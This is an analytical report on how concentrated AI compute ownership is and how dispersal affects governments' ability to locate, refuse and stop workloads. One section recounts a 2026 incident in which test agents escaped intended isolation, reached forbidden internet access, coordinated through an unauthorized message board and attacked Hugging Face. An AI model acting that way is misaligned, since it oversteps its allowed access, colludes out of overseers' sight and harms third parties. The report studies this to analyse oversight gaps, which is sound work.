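The table shows the largest owners' combined shares at the end of 2025 and what they would be if the top-five share fell to 60%. The 60% scenario assumes that the five lose share in proportion to their size, while xAI (now part of SpaceX) and CoreWeave keep theirs.

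| Owners included | Combined share, end of 2025 | If the top five held 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 25% | 21% |
| Plus Microsoft | 42% | 36% |
| Plus Amazon | 55% | 46% |
| Plus Meta | 66% | 56% |
| Plus Oracle | 71% | 60% |
| Plus CoreWeave | 75% | 64% |
| Plus xAI | 78% | 67% |

At the end of 2025, a government could have reached over half of the world's AI compute by contacting three companies, and three-quarters by contacting six. The rest was spread across China and dozens of smaller owners.

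If the top-five share fell to 60%, the government would need four companies instead of three to reach half of the compute. Reaching three-quarters would be much harder, because the seven largest companies would have only 67%. The government would need 15 companies in total if each of the next owners had 1%, and 23 if each had 0.5%. In a world with 50 million H100e, 1% is about the most that any neocloud except CoreWeave could have, judging by CoreWeave's claim that no other neocloud operated more than about 500 megawatts in mid-2026.

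A short list of holders is most useful when a government needs a lot of compute at once. If it wanted a tenth of the world's supply for an emergency defense effort, Google alone could provide it. Getting the same amount from companies with 0.5% each would take 20 agreements.

### How much compute lies outside the five?

The top five owners' share can stay the same while everyone else's compute grows quickly. Owners outside the top five had 29% of the world's 20 million H100e at the end of 2025, or 5.8 million. If they still had 29% when the world's stock reached 50 million, they would have 14.5 million. At 40%, they would have 20 million, as much as the whole world had a year earlier.

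If the world had 50 million H100e, the five would have to own 88% of it to limit everyone else to 5.8 million. None of the scenarios for 2028 comes close to that share, so the compute outside the five will almost certainly grow whether or not their share does.

The cluster that trained Astra had at least 250,000 H100e. In raw computing power, 5.8 million H100e is enough for 23 clusters of 250,000, and 14.5 million is enough for 58. At Epoch AI's median rate, 14.5 million H100e could also do the work of about 210 million people on tasks that AI could already do in 2025. The low end of Epoch AI's interval gives 12 million people.

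But these chips have many owners, and a frontier training run needs a large number of closely connected chips. Epoch AI reports that Tesla said it had the equivalent of 120,000 H100s for training in September 2025. If all of those chips worked together as efficiently as xAI's, Tesla could have repeated the Grok 4 run in about 85 days. However, Tesla had less than half the compute of the Astra cluster, and most other owners outside the five had less than Tesla.

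Suppose that 300 smaller owners share 17% of a stock of 50 million H100e equally, leaving out CoreWeave, SpaceX and China's official purchases. Each would have about 28,000 H100e, and would need a year to train Grok 4 but could run 130,000 agents at the rate estimated above. Splitting up compute therefore leaves most holders with too little to train a frontier model, but all of them have enough to run one that someone else trained.

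Real companies differ in size, and a few neoclouds may soon be large enough to host a frontier training run. The number of very large clusters is a better measure of who could train a new frontier model than the number of owners. The largest known AI data center, Amazon's Indiana campus for Anthropic, has about 700,000 H100 equivalents, according to Epoch AI. A government that monitored every site at least a third that size would cover any cluster big enough to match Astra's, unless a developer linked several smaller sites.

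### The attack on Hugging Face

Knowing who holds the compute doesn't guarantee that anyone will stop a dangerous workload in time. Between July 10 and 13, 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while OpenAI was testing their hacking abilities. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that in late May an internal team had seen an agent use an unauthorized message board and gain forbidden internet access. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16, but OpenAI didn't notice the suspicious activity until July 19 and connected it to Hugging Face the next day.

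METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, investigated with OpenAI's cooperation. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another, and that about 700 joined the attack. Many of those agents' runs had ended by July 12, a week before OpenAI started shutting down the tests.

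OpenAI knew who was using the compute, because it was the user, and it could end the tests at any time, but it didn't recognize that it needed to. The team that saw the early signs and the leaders who handled a related security problem on July 5 didn't have the same information. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several warnings.

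The agents' share of OpenAI's compute was probably tiny. At the rate estimated above, 1,200 agents would need about 260 H100e, or 0.015% of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025. These agents did an unusual amount of reasoning, so they may have used more, but even ten times as much would have been 0.15%. A small workload can be just as hard to spot inside a large holder's data centers as inside a small holder's, though a government may find it easier to contact one large holder than 100 small ones.

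We can't tell from one incident whether a smaller company would have done better or worse. OpenAI was running the tests with weaker safeguards than it uses for its ordinary products. But it knew its models better than a neocloud would, and it could read the agents' written reasoning, which a cloud company usually wouldn't see. If a neocloud's customer had been running similar agents, the neocloud might have learned about the attack only when the victim complained.

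OpenAI expects many other developers' models, including open-source ones, to have comparable abilities soon. The next compute holder that needs to notice such an attack may therefore be a company that has never trained a frontier model and has no team watching for misbehaving agents.

### More places to ask for compute

A customer who fails one provider's checks can try another. Suppose that every provider independently turns away a dangerous customer 95% of the time. The chance that at least one of *n* providers accepts the customer is:

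1 − 0.95^*n*

The chance is 30% with seven providers, 79% with 30, and almost 100% with 300. Only providers with enough spare capacity count, so someone looking for 250,000 H100e has very few to choose from, while someone looking for 215 H100e may have hundreds.

For small workloads, it hardly matters whether the top-five share is 71% or 60%, because there are already enough small providers for a persistent customer to find a careless one. Better screening could make a large difference, though. If each provider independently caught 99.9% of dangerous customers, such a customer who tried 300 providers would have a 26% chance of getting past at least one. Providers could reduce that chance further by telling one another whom they had refused.

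Keeping compute with the five largest companies would help control small users' access only if most other providers disappeared, which nobody expects. This weakens the case for relying on concentration to control access.

### What dispersal protects against

The main argument for spreading compute among more holders is that a failure at any one of them would affect less of the world's supply. If Google lost control of all its compute, the failure could affect 25% of that supply. A failure at a company with 0.5% would leave the other 99.5% untouched, and the other holders could help with the response.

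Dispersal makes a very large loss less likely, but it doesn't reduce the average loss. Suppose every holder has a 2% chance of a serious failure each year. If one company owned all the world's compute, there would be a 2% chance of losing all of it. With 50 equal holders, an average of one would fail each year, losing 2% of the compute. The average annual loss is 2% in both cases. If small companies have weaker security than Google, spreading compute among them would increase the average loss while still making a very large loss less likely.

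Spreading compute across more providers protects the supply of chips, but it can make a model easier to steal. A thief needs only one copy, and a lab that rents from more providers may have to keep copies in more places. If each place had a 2% chance of a theft in a given year and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one theft that year would be about 10% with five places and 18% with ten.

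Dispersal can also prevent one company or government from directing most of the world's AI compute. This matters if the company's managers make a bad decision, or if a government uses its authority over compute to silence opponents or favor its allies. But dispersal only offers this protection if the new owners are independent of the old ones. All five of the largest owners are American, as are CoreWeave and SpaceX, so the share held by companies under US law would fall if chips moved from Google to a European owner and operator, but not if they moved to CoreWeave.

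### When many owners depend on the same company

Spreading chips among several owners provides little protection against a tenant's bad decision if that tenant rents from all of them. OpenAI has rented mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and according to Epoch AI, OpenAI added Google in 2025 and Amazon in February 2026. OpenAI could deploy a dangerous model on chips from all five suppliers.

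Having more suppliers also makes OpenAI harder to cut off. When it depended mainly on Microsoft, one company could have taken away most of its compute. Now several suppliers would have to act together, and each could worry that the others would take over its contract. A government that wants to stop OpenAI may find it easier to give the order to OpenAI itself.

Companies that run the same model can respond differently to a problem with it. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own customers, so it could stop serving one even if OpenAI objected. But a flaw in the software they share could affect both companies at the same time.

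A shared chip supplier creates another common weakness. A serious flaw in Nvidia's software, or a malicious update sent to its customers, could affect hundreds of owners at once. Google's TPUs would partly protect the compute base. If neoclouds gained share from Google by buying Nvidia chips, ownership would spread, but the compute base would depend more on Nvidia.

### How each trend affects control

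The table compares each trend with a baseline in which an American hyperscaler holds the same chips in the United States and rents them to outside customers. It applies the four tests of controllability from the viewpoint of lawful authorities in general. The text below covers cases where one government gains at another's expense.

| Trend | Location is known | User is known | User can be refused | Workload can be stopped |
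|---|---|---|---|---|
| More neoclouds | Slightly worse | Worse | Mixed | About the same |
| More chips owned by labs | About the same | Better | Much worse | Worse |
| More national programs | Better for the host state | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed |
| More sites in the Gulf | About the same for now | Slightly worse | Mixed | Better for the host state |
| More Chinese chips in China | Worse outside China | Worse outside China | Worse outside China | Worse outside China |

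Neoclouds' smaller sites are harder to spot, though Nvidia's planned monitoring could help with those abroad. Resale through companies like Microsoft can hide the final user. Each new neocloud is another operator that can refuse to serve a lab, but it also gives small customers another place to apply. Neocloud staff can usually stop a workload as precisely as a hyperscaler's staff can.

**Lab-owned chips.** If Anthropic runs its own TPUs, authorities know who is using them, but they lose the separate cloud company that might have refused Anthropic or noticed its agents misbehaving. This loss of an outside check is greater than with any other trend that keeps chips under US law, and the July incident suggests that it is serious. So far it affects few chips, since Anthropic's whole order would be roughly 3% of a stock of 50 million chips.

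Under national programs, the host government can find and inspect a site on its own soil more easily than one abroad. Public computing centers vet their users, but a new regional cloud company may do this less well than a hyperscaler. If the company has few security staff, it may also be slower to stop an attack at night or over a weekend. When a government runs its own chips, no outside operator can refuse its requests.

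The location of the largest Gulf site is public, but that could change if the UAE moves data halls underground. Having customers from many countries would make it harder to check their identities. Refusal of a workload depends on whether Oracle or the UAE government runs the chips. The UAE can stop workloads at the site, which it couldn't do if the chips were in Virginia, while the US keeps its authority over any American operator. The global effect is small for now because little of the planned capacity is running.

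When a Chinese company moves its work from a rented data center in Malaysia to Huawei chips in China, Beijing gains most of the control that the US and Malaysian governments lose. Smuggled chips are harder for both sides to control, since Beijing may not know where they are either. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts smuggled chips at roughly a third of China's total compute. In a crisis, the US would have to persuade Beijing to halt the work running on any chips in China.
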